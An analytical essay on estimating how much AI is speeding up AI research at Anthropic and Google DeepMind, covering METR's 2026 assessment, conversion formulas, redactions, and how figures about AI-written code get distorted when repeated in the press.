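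The system card gives some support to this reading by describing the survey result as uplift "on individual tasks". But Anthropic says it combined this uplift with an elasticity for researchers' output, and a gain on individual tasks is not the same as a gain in output. If Anthropic treated 4x as the increase in researchers' output, it overestimated how much AI was speeding up progress in April. It could still have overestimated how far away a doubling was if its elasticity was too low.

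Diminishing returns could also explain part of the gap. According to the card, returns to research effort diminish over time, which Greenblatt's formula leaves out. Suppose each year's research progress takes 1.6 times as much effort as the year before. Fitting two years' progress into one then takes 2.6 times the first year's effort (1 + 1.6) instead of twice as much. With an exponent of 0.55, the researcher uplift needed to double research progress for a whole year rises from 3.5x to about 5.7x, which still leaves most of the gap to 40x unexplained.

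A tighter bottleneck in computing power could explain all of it. Anthropic stresses that researchers have to test promising ideas at scale, and the Cobb-Douglas function may overstate how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. The CES function that Kwa used for code allows a stricter limit. With the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and an elasticity of substitution of about 0.56 between researchers and computing power, a researcher uplift of 4 makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, and making it twice as fast takes an uplift of about 40. If the elasticity is 0.5, no uplift can double the pace, because the fixed supply of chips caps the speed-up at about 1.8.

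The two functions give similar results for an uplift of 4 (1.5 and 1.75) but very different estimates of the uplift needed to double progress. It is therefore hard to tell from experience with today's models which function is right. Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to Cobb-Douglas. If so, a lab that relies on the stricter function will believe it has plenty of warning when it has little.

The two sides disagree much less about the present. Anthropic's figures imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3 in April 2026, and Greenblatt's guess implies a factor of about 1.2. But on Greenblatt's estimates, researcher uplift had to grow only 3.4-fold, from 1.55 to 5.3, for the speed of AI progress to double, while on Anthropic's it had to grow tenfold.

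## Measuring whether a lab is speeding up

The formulas that convert researcher uplift into a progress speed-up rely on constants that nobody has measured. An evaluator can avoid these formulas by tracking how good a lab's models are over time and checking whether they are improving faster than before. If they are, the evaluator still has to work out how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR did this at Anthropic in the fall of 2026 and concluded that progress had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. Google DeepMind examined its own progress that October and found no significant speed-up.

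### How to measure a change of pace

The evaluator first needs a score that can compare models released years apart. A single benchmark is not enough, because a test that was hard in 2024 may be saturated by 2026. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine results from many benchmarks. The index treats each result as depending on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Two models can then have comparable scores even if they share no benchmarks, provided that results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

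The next step is to fit a line that can bend at some date, *T*:

score = a + b₁ × t (before *T*)

score = a + b₁ × T + b₂ × (t − T) (after *T*)

Here *t* is time in years, *a* is the starting score, and *b₁* and *b₂* are the points gained per year before and after the bend. The lab's new pace is *b₂*/*b₁* times its old one. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on LessWrong, gives the recent slope in METR's data on Anthropic as about 29 points a year. METR's main estimate of the ratio is 1.9, so the earlier slope must have been about 15 points a year.

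Whether progress has accelerated can depend on the scale used. Suppose three models, released a year apart, can do tasks that take people one hour, four hours and 32 hours. The second year's gain is more than nine times the first year's in hours (28 against 3), but only 1.5 times as large in doublings (three against two). A capability index has no natural unit, so the evaluator has to assume how far apart easy and hard tasks are.

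A change of slope also doesn't show what caused it. When Epoch AI studied whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it fit three metrics best by giving reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, a separate trend line. That line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Over the same few months, developers had begun using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power per answer. Those changes could explain the steeper slope even if AI did none of the research. Progress on a fourth metric, from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, had not accelerated.

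### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

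METR received benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, along with the dates on which most employees could first use them. These dates matter because a company can hold one model back for six weeks and the next for six months, and the public record would show a slowdown that never happened. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try these models itself or ask to.

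METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it, from March 2024. In the main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Based on this and on evidence it could not publish, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The team said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

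The result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. This makes the finding somewhat more credible, because people who expect a small effect have less reason to choose an analysis that produces a large one.

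### How firm the 1.9 is

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

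The estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 less reliable than the 1.9. The industry-wide estimate also covers companies that may get less help from AI than Anthropic does, so it could be lower even if 1.9 were exactly right for Anthropic.

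A slow start to the baseline period would also inflate the ratio. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, a little over halfway through METR's baseline period. Suppose Anthropic's scores had risen by 10 points a year for the first 11 months of that period and by 22 points a year for the remaining eight. The average would be about 15 points a year. The recent pace of 29 would be nearly twice that average, but only 1.3 times the pace Anthropic had reached by the summer of 2025. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

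The data might also show a jump instead of a bend. Anthropic's scores would have risen by the same 29 points over the year if they had kept rising by 15 points a year and leapt by another 14 when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Both explanations fit the past year, but over the next year the scores would rise by 15 points after a jump and by 29 after a bend.

Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could support the case for the jump, but that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. As Anthropic added newer models, the estimated ratio rose from about 1.7, in a recent system card, to METR's 1.9. dprkay accepts that there was more than a jump, but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. That would still be a large acceleration, and it seems a reasonable middle position, since the Mythos models belong to a larger family than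 the Opus models before them and a lab can get a one-off gain by training a bigger model.

### Reading impact off capability tests

METR's method uses a series of capability scores to measure impact. The series shows how quickly a lab produces better models, which are the main output of AI research. This works as long as the scores track the quality of the models and other evidence establishes the cause of any speedup. Anthropic's statement that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up development is still correct, because a model's score on one date shows only what that model can do.

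AECI mostly measures quality on well-specified tasks, which are also the easiest for developers to train on. If Anthropic had moved effort from open-ended skills to tasks with checkable answers, AECI would rise faster even if the models overall improved no faster than before. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the newest models' scores depend on the few tests that are still hard for them, which could make the slope too steep or too shallow.

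Even if the models are improving twice as fast, their usefulness may not be growing twice as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant but says it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work. A model that gains 29 points in a year instead of 15 may solve many more programming problems but remain just as bad at choosing between research proposals.

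### Dividing up the acceleration

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

An 80% share of a doubling does not mean that AI doubled the pace. If the lab now progresses *r* times as fast as before, and AI caused a fraction *f* of the increase, then without AI it would be progressing at 1 + (1 − f)(r − 1) times the old pace. The progress speed-up from AI is

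r / (1 + (1 − f)(r − 1))

With *r* = 2 and *f* = 0.8, the lab would have been going 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI, so AI sped it up by a factor of 1.67 (2/1.2). The table gives the speed-up for other values of the pace *r* that METR would not rule out, and for smaller and larger shares *f*.

| New pace compared with old | AI caused half the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
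|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.13x | 1.23x | 1.3x |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.67x | 2x |
| 3x | 1.5x | 2.14x | 3x |

These figures assume that Anthropic would have at least kept up its old pace without AI. It might have slowed down, since improvements tend to get harder to find. If the pace doubled with AI but would have fallen to 0.8 times its old level without it, AI's contribution would be a factor of 2.5 (2/0.8).

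Of the possible causes, METR most confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic has trained its models with increasing amounts of compute for years, and steady growth of that kind helps produce a steady slope. Compute would make the slope steeper only if its growth rate increased.

A lab could also speed up by moving computing power from safety research to making its models more capable. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR's finding about training compute makes such a shift less likely to be the main cause of a speedup, but it does not directly cover computing power for experiments.

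Hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the speed-up. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Both may be right about their own teams. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

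Progress may also have become easier for reasons unrelated to how much work went into it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning. After a lab finds a productive new training method, the same number of researchers can make larger gains for a while. Because researchers used AI to develop such methods further, any split of the credit between the method and the AI is somewhat arbitrary.

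METR also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The acceleration has therefore come mainly from AI that helps people. This supports METR's complaint in May that Anthropic, in its February risk report, had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

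### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has sped up progress a great deal, it must have sped up researchers even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation starts with a doubling of overall progress and follows the same two steps as Greenblatt's conversion, but weights labor and computing power for experiments equally. For overall progress to double, research has to go perhaps two to three times as fast, which requires an uplift of 4x to 9x for researchers. Cotra raises this to about 10x because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

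In October, Anthropic employees voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, estimating that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Cotra finds the agreement with 10x striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Cotra's figure also attributes the whole doubling to AI. If AI's own contribution is a factor of 1.67, Greenblatt's conversion gives a researcher uplift of about 3.5 before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. By the same conversion, 12x would make AI progress nearly three times as fast, which is at the edge of what METR considers possible. Anthropic claimed in April that a doubling would take about 40x. On that relationship, a reported 12x would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, which is close to METR's judgment. Staff answered different polls in April and October, so the match may be a coincidence,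 but it suggests that employees' answers are much higher than their true researcher uplift.

The result also bears on whether a shortage of computing power keeps extra researchers from helping much. Davidson argues that a speed-up of about 2x from labor alone rules out the strong form of this view. It does count against the strictest versions, but a factor of 1.67 would still be possible if researchers and computing power were such poor substitutes that AI could never speed up progress by more than 1.8x. In that case, Anthropic would be close to the limit. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but its analysis of this question is not public.

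### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's text, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

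Outsiders can partly check only one of METR's two main numbers, the doubling. They can see the AECI scores, fit their own lines and argue about jumps and bends, as dprkay did. They can't do the same for the 80% because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, so the attribution to AI is an expert opinion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question, but other experts could have assessed it themselves.

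Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the executive responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He also conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Readers who have to rely on METR's judgment have some reason to trust it. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict then reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies by criticizing redactions. That pressure would tend to make an evaluator gentler, but METR's conclusion was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public statements.

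### Anthropic's statements about a factor of two

Cotra writes that the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for crossing its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the acceleration comes from AI automating research, rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

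In April 2026, when it put the uplift needed for a doubling at about 40x, Anthropic considered itself well short of one.

Anthropic's public risk report in August was less definite, saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic by then had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos, and that it did not plan to release it.

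The private version of the report, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" was an accurate summary of a central estimate of 1.97, but a reader who saw only that phrase might reasonably have guessed 1.3 or 1.5. The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its review of the August report, METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

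In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met it. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The statement "Anthropic has met its threshold for a doubling" does not mean that Anthropic has observed AI double its pace, because the policy accepts either observation or expectation. A lab whose pace is 1.7 times the old one, and rising by 0.1 a month, could declare the threshold met today because it expects to reach 2 in three months. Including expectations is sensible in a safety policy because a warning is more useful before the doubling happens, but outsiders cannot test an expectation against today's models.

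Cotra argues that METR's findings show the threshold had already been crossed in the observed sense. Her case is good but depends on how both conditions are read. METR compared the recent pace with a 19-month average, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which could be higher. AECI covers well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns overall capabilities. If AI itself has to account for a full doubling, METR's central figures fall short, because they put AI's contribution at a factor of only 1.67. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable if it is enough for total progress to have doubled and for AI to be the main cause.

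### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind published its own assessment in *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), the safety report for the first Gemini 4 model. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the lab found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

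The report also put the share of code changes that still needed a human to steer or contribute at about 88%. A change would count towards that share whether a person typed one sentence of instructions or wrote half the code, so the figure isn't evidence that AI plays a small part. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index found no work that AI did with little or no human involvement, yet METR still thinks Anthropic has sped up a great deal. The steady index at Google DeepMind is more direct evidence against acceleration there.

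In a Financial Times interview on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The phrase often refers to an AI system that improves itself without people, but *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and fix bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

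AI can be a major factor in a lab's gains even if the gains arrive no faster than before. For example, suppose progress would have slowed to 0.7 times its old pace without AI, but AI kept it at the old pace. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of 1.43, and the index would still rise in a straight line. A steady rise therefore doesn't rule out an impact from AI, and a faster rise could have other causes.

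The lab might also have learned something in the intervening weeks. It released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and Kavukcuoglu credited AI with both the faster schedule and the better models. But Faisal describes the four as different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release several versions of one generation without making faster progress. The later models' scores on the same internal index would be better evidence than the release dates.

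### Why the two labs' results differ

Some of the difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is probably real. A Google DeepMind employee who worked on training models said that the company had not prioritized agentic coding while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). FutureSearch notes that Argon debuted ninth on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. A lab with weaker coding agents would get less help from them. Google also has a much older codebase, and the software company that He and colleagues studied gained least from AI in its oldest code.

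The labs also measured different things, each using its own index. Even within a single index, METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's assumptions. Google DeepMind also had an above-trend model in October, which it attributed to computing power and investment. One model above the trend could be a jump, the start of an upward bend in the trend, or luck. Anthropic's data looked much the same to people who could see only its public models, and the bend became convincing only with the scores of several unreleased models.

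Who attributes the acceleration to AI may also matter. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI after weeks of access, while Google DeepMind gave its own explanation of Argon's score. A lab has reasons to find little acceleration in a safety report, because finding a lot could oblige it to take precautions. It also has reasons to emphasize AI's contribution in a newspaper interview about its products. Anthropic's incentives were mixed too, since its chief executive was calling for a slowdown while the company prepared to sell shares.

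Different definitions explain the contrast between Google DeepMind's two statements better than they explain its difference from Anthropic. In the interview, "recursive self-improvement" referred to AI's role in the research, while "no significant speed-up" in the safety report referred to the pace of research. Google DeepMind's index and METR's estimate both concern pace, so the gap between the labs must reflect either a real difference in progress or a quirk of measurement in at least one lab's data. An outside evaluator could find out which by scoring both labs' internal models on the same tests and dating each model by when most staff could first use it.

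## How claims change when they are repeated

METR limited its estimate for Anthropic to well-specified tasks, stated the comparison period and gave a wide range. Most people see such a figure in a headline or in someone else's argument, where these qualifications are often missing.

### Amodei's forecast

The best-known claim about AI and coding began as a forecast about adoption. In an interview in March 2025, Dario Amodei said he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. Amodei did not make clear whose code he meant. He said programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions.

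When the six-month prediction period ended in September, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The prediction came true only at the top of that range. At 70%, people still write 30 of every 100 lines, three times as many as at 90%.

In October, Amodei discussed the forecast on stage with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Amodei said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model was really writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

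The reply changes the claim a great deal. Suppose a company has ten teams that write equal amounts of code. If AI writes 90% of the code on three teams and 33% on the other seven, it writes about 50% of the company's code. Someone could fairly say that AI writes 90% of the code "on many teams", but 90% would be far too high for the whole company.

The claim made on stage was that AI writes 90% of the code for "many teams" at Anthropic. A news report in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, applies the figure to "most teams" in its first sentence and to the whole company in its headline.

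According to the same article, Amodei also said that teams were roughly ten times as productive. This is a claim about impact, which a share of code can't support. Assuming that people would otherwise have written every line AI now writes would give a factor of ten, though Amodei may have had another basis for the figure. Two months earlier, in the company's survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated their average productivity gain at 50%.

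Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code unit, was more careful that month. In an article by the US broadcaster NPR, published by Michigan Public as *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), he said that Claude Code wrote "most code" but declined to give a percentage because Anthropic was still working out how to measure it precisely.

### Greenblatt's audit

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt checked the forecast just over seven months after it was made. Greenblatt concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams and about 50% across the company. Counting every script that was at all useful would bring the share closer to 90%. Greenblatt also guessed that AI was making engineers less than twice as productive, since much of the extra code had little value.

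Greenblatt therefore judged that the forecast had not come true, even on a generous reading. That reading covered only Anthropic's own code, not all professional software, and included lines that nobody would have written without AI, as long as they were code of a kind people sometimes write. If Amodei meant the whole industry, the forecast missed by much more. In Sonar's 2025 survey, developers who already used AI at work estimated its share of their code at 42% on average.

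The evidence for the 50% figure is thin. Greenblatt drew on Amodei's public statements, a claim of 90% an Anthropic employee made at a conference, and private discussions with Anthropic employees. The private discussions probably mattered most, because none of the public statements pointed to 50%. Outsiders can't check those discussions, and Greenblatt does not report how many people took part or how they knew. If they were generalizing from their own teams, the estimate could easily be off by 10 or 20 percentage points.

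Later evidence fits the audit fairly well. In June 2026 Anthropic gave a similar explanation for why its leaders' figure was higher than its measured share, saying that the leaders were including scripts and experimental code. Greenblatt had also predicted that AI's share would reach 90% nine to 15 months after Amodei's original forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic measured a share of over 80% of merged code, but the measurement missed some of Claude's work, so the true share may have been close to 90%. Amodei's forecast was probably several months early, but it was right about the direction.

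Greenblatt criticized Amodei more for calling the forecast true than for making it. He put little blame on the journalists, because Amodei's first statement was so definite and the correction so brief. That is fair to reporters who had only the first statement, but it is a weaker excuse for a headline directly above the words "most teams".

### A headline about 100%

By January 2026 Cherny was willing to give a number for his own code. He wrote on X that Claude had written 100% of it for more than two months, including 22 pull requests on one day and 27 the day before. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon also reported no longer writing any code. Nolan (2026) covered both posts for Fortune in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*.

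In the full headline, "100% of their code" could mean the engineers' code or the companies'. It is accurate for the two engineers. But many readers will think of the companies because their names appear next to "100%", especially since the article opens with the claim that Anthropic's engineers "are no longer writing the code that powers their products". Cherny encouraged this reading by estimating "pretty much 100%" for the rest of Anthropic.

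Further down, Nolan reports that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%. For Claude Code, the product Cherny runs, it was about 90%. The article gives no company-wide figure for OpenAI. Two people who have stopped writing code by hand show that it is possible to work this way, but not how many of their colleagues do.

Cherny's 100% described one person's code. Four months later, Anthropic measured AI's share of merged lines across the company at just over 80%. The figures differ because they measure different code, not because AI's share fell.

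Some coverage also dropped the word "merged". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported the figure as a share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, but The Next Web's headline referred to 80% of Anthropic's "own code". This omission made AI's role look smaller, because Anthropic's leaders put Claude's share of all code, including scripts, at 90% or more.

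### METR's estimate in the news

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the Associated Press story on METR's assessment, begins with the claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The limit to well-specified tasks appears several paragraphs later, followed further down by the warning that messier tasks may not have sped up. ABC News left out both the limit and the word "around" in the summary it gave search engines and social media for *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

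METR estimated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models were rising. "Developing its systems twice as quickly" could also mean that Anthropic releases twice as many models or finishes each one in half the time, neither of which METR estimated.

Saying "a year ago" also changes the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sped up during those 19 months, it was already progressing faster than that average a year ago, so its pace has less than doubled since. Cotra, who works at METR, made the same mistake as the journalists by describing the baseline as the previous twelve months. Chan and Huamani quote a clearer sentence from METR, which compares Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year with its progress over the two years before.

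Other retellings changed the cause of the acceleration. Newsroom America, summarizing an article about a later METR report, said the assessment was that AI "might be accelerating AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two". METR's factor of two covered acceleration from all causes, and its guess about AI's share implies a factor of about 1.67 from AI alone.

Chan and Huamani also write that METR found no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress, such as limits on computing power. Taken literally, this would mean that more chips wouldn't help Anthropic. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is more plausible, because a lab can be short of chips and still speed up.

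EconoTimes' headline, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), is shorter than the Associated Press's but specifies both the measure and the period. The line below it is less helpful because it states that METR "cited no decisive evidence" that AI drove the gain, which could lead readers to think that METR had little evidence. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell how strong it was.

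Test results also lose their conditions when they are repeated. Anthropic itself wrote that METR had found Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours", although a time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work. The Next Web described the measure as the length of tasks AI can "reliably" complete, but it is based on a 50% success rate.

In Anthropic's experiment on research decisions, a judge preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and later 64%, at moments Anthropic had picked because the researcher had taken a detour. The Next Web also reported these figures as how often Claude had "matched the human's judgment", without mentioning how the moments were picked. Without that condition, the results seem to show that Claude usually makes better research decisions than people do.

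### Slippage that makes AI look weaker

In METR's 2025 trial, tasks took experienced developers 19% longer with AI. Skeptics sometimes cite this as proof that AI can't code, which turns a finding about impact into a claim about capability. Suppose a developer would need 100 minutes to write a program by hand. With AI, she spends 25 minutes explaining what she wants, 15 waiting, and 79 checking the result, for a total of 119 minutes. She has taken 19% longer, even though AI wrote every line and the program works.

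The trial is also a poor guide to AI's impact today, because its tools date from early 2025. It timed a fixed list of tasks, and measures of speed can miss the ways AI helps people with more valuable tasks, as METR (2026) noted in a survey report from May.

The trial offers a better reason to distrust self-reports, since the developers mistakenly thought AI had sped them up. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *wunan's Shortform* used it this way to reject a median self-reported uplift of 2x among heavy users of a new model. Some discount is reasonable, but the trial doesn't justify reducing the gain to zero. Even if these users misjudged their speed as badly as the developers in the trial did, a reported 2x would still mean a real uplift of 1.12x to 1.34x, depending on how the correction is made.

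Another mistake is to reject the claim that AI writes a high share of a company's code because the engineers still have their jobs. Amodei complained in September 2025 that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". They were judging a claim about adoption by its effect on employment. If engineers spend half their time coding, and AI does 90% of that without supervision, it frees 45% of their time. A company with a long list of things to build has good reason to keep them all.

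Amodei argued at the October event that a company might even need more engineers, because each could get more done. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, similarly told NPR he found it plausible that AI could write a high percentage of code while the work still needed as many people or more, because an engineer's job is to "deliver systems that solve problems", not to type.

Amodei was right that the lack of layoffs doesn't disprove the 90% figure, but it doesn't support the figure either, since a company where AI wrote 50% of the code would probably have kept its engineers too. His reply also didn't address the better objection, that AI's average share of merged code was well below 90%.

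Figures that were reasonable when published can also become too low. Greenblatt's 50% was an estimate for October 2025 and is far out of date as a figure for Anthropic's current share. The Michigan Public article from the same month said that dramatic improvements in capability had "begun to seem elusive", but METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since then as before.

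### Incentives

A speaker can give a misleading impression without lying, because several true figures are usually available. If Greenblatt was right, Amodei could have said in October 2025 that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged code, closer to 90% of all its code, or 90% on some teams. Someone who sells a coding tool will naturally remember the higher figures, and Nolan acknowledges that people in the industry have reasons to hype their own tools. But incentives don't fully determine what people say, since Cherny had the same product to sell and declined to give NPR a percentage.

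Past predictions create incentives too. Amodei had a reason to conclude that his forecast had come true, and Greenblatt, who had predicted that it wouldn't, had a reason to conclude that it had failed. Greenblatt disclosed this and explained how the verdict depended on which code counted. Greenblatt also worried that the audit would discourage forecasts, and offered to praise AI executives who made meaningful, checkable ones. The concern is sensible, because executives who expect ridicule for a near miss can make their predictions too vague to check.

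Companies raising money usually benefit from claiming fast progress, but selling shares to the public also brings legal risk. In the United States, investors can sue over materially misleading statements or omissions in the filing for a stock market listing. This risk encourages cautious phrases such as "may imminently meet", which Anthropic used in early November 2026 about its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic could have defended the phrase whether it met the threshold the next week or a year later, so the phrase is weak evidence about the pace of research. The amended filing a week later, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, is stronger evidence of what the company believed.

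Greenblatt likewise trusts precise claims in Anthropic's system cards more than Amodei's offhand remarks, because the system card claims are subject to more safeguards against falsehood. Formal documents can still mislead by what they emphasize. METR concluded that the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" in Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

People who warn about AI have a reason to emphasize fast progress, because it makes the danger seem closer. Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down while METR was investigating Anthropic's acceleration. But concern about risk doesn't always lead people to make higher estimates. Greenblatt put the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%, and still argued that Anthropic's 90% figure was too high.

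Employees have their own reasons to slant what they report. Some engineers told NPR that they felt pressure to make up work that appeared to use AI, to please their superiors. One at Amazon described a culture in which anyone who did not become more efficient with AI was assumed to be using it wrongly. Amazon said that it does not require staff to use AI. Engineers under such pressure may exaggerate how much AI helps them, while those who fear that AI will devalue their skills may understate it. A self-interested claim can still be true, but knowing a speaker's incentives helps readers decide which figures most need checking.

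### Three claims rewritten

The headline "Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code" rested on Amodei's conversation with Benioff. That evidence supports a narrower claim:

> Anthropic's chief executive says AI writes 90% of the code on many of the company's teams.

This version keeps the attribution, because Amodei offered no measurement, and it doesn't imply a figure for the whole company.

Chan and Huamani opened with Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's evidence supports this:

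METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did on average over the previous 19 months, and that AI is probably the main cause of the speedup.

A longer version would add that METR would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3.

The Michigan Public article described METR's trial as finding that engineers who used AI were 19% slower than "peers who did not". A more accurate version would be:

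> In a trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took about 19% longer to complete tasks in projects they knew well when they could use the AI tools of the time.

METR randomly assigned tasks, not people, so the same developers worked both with and without AI, and there was no separate group of peers. The date matters even more than the design, because without it a reader in late 2026 would probably assume the result applies to current tools.
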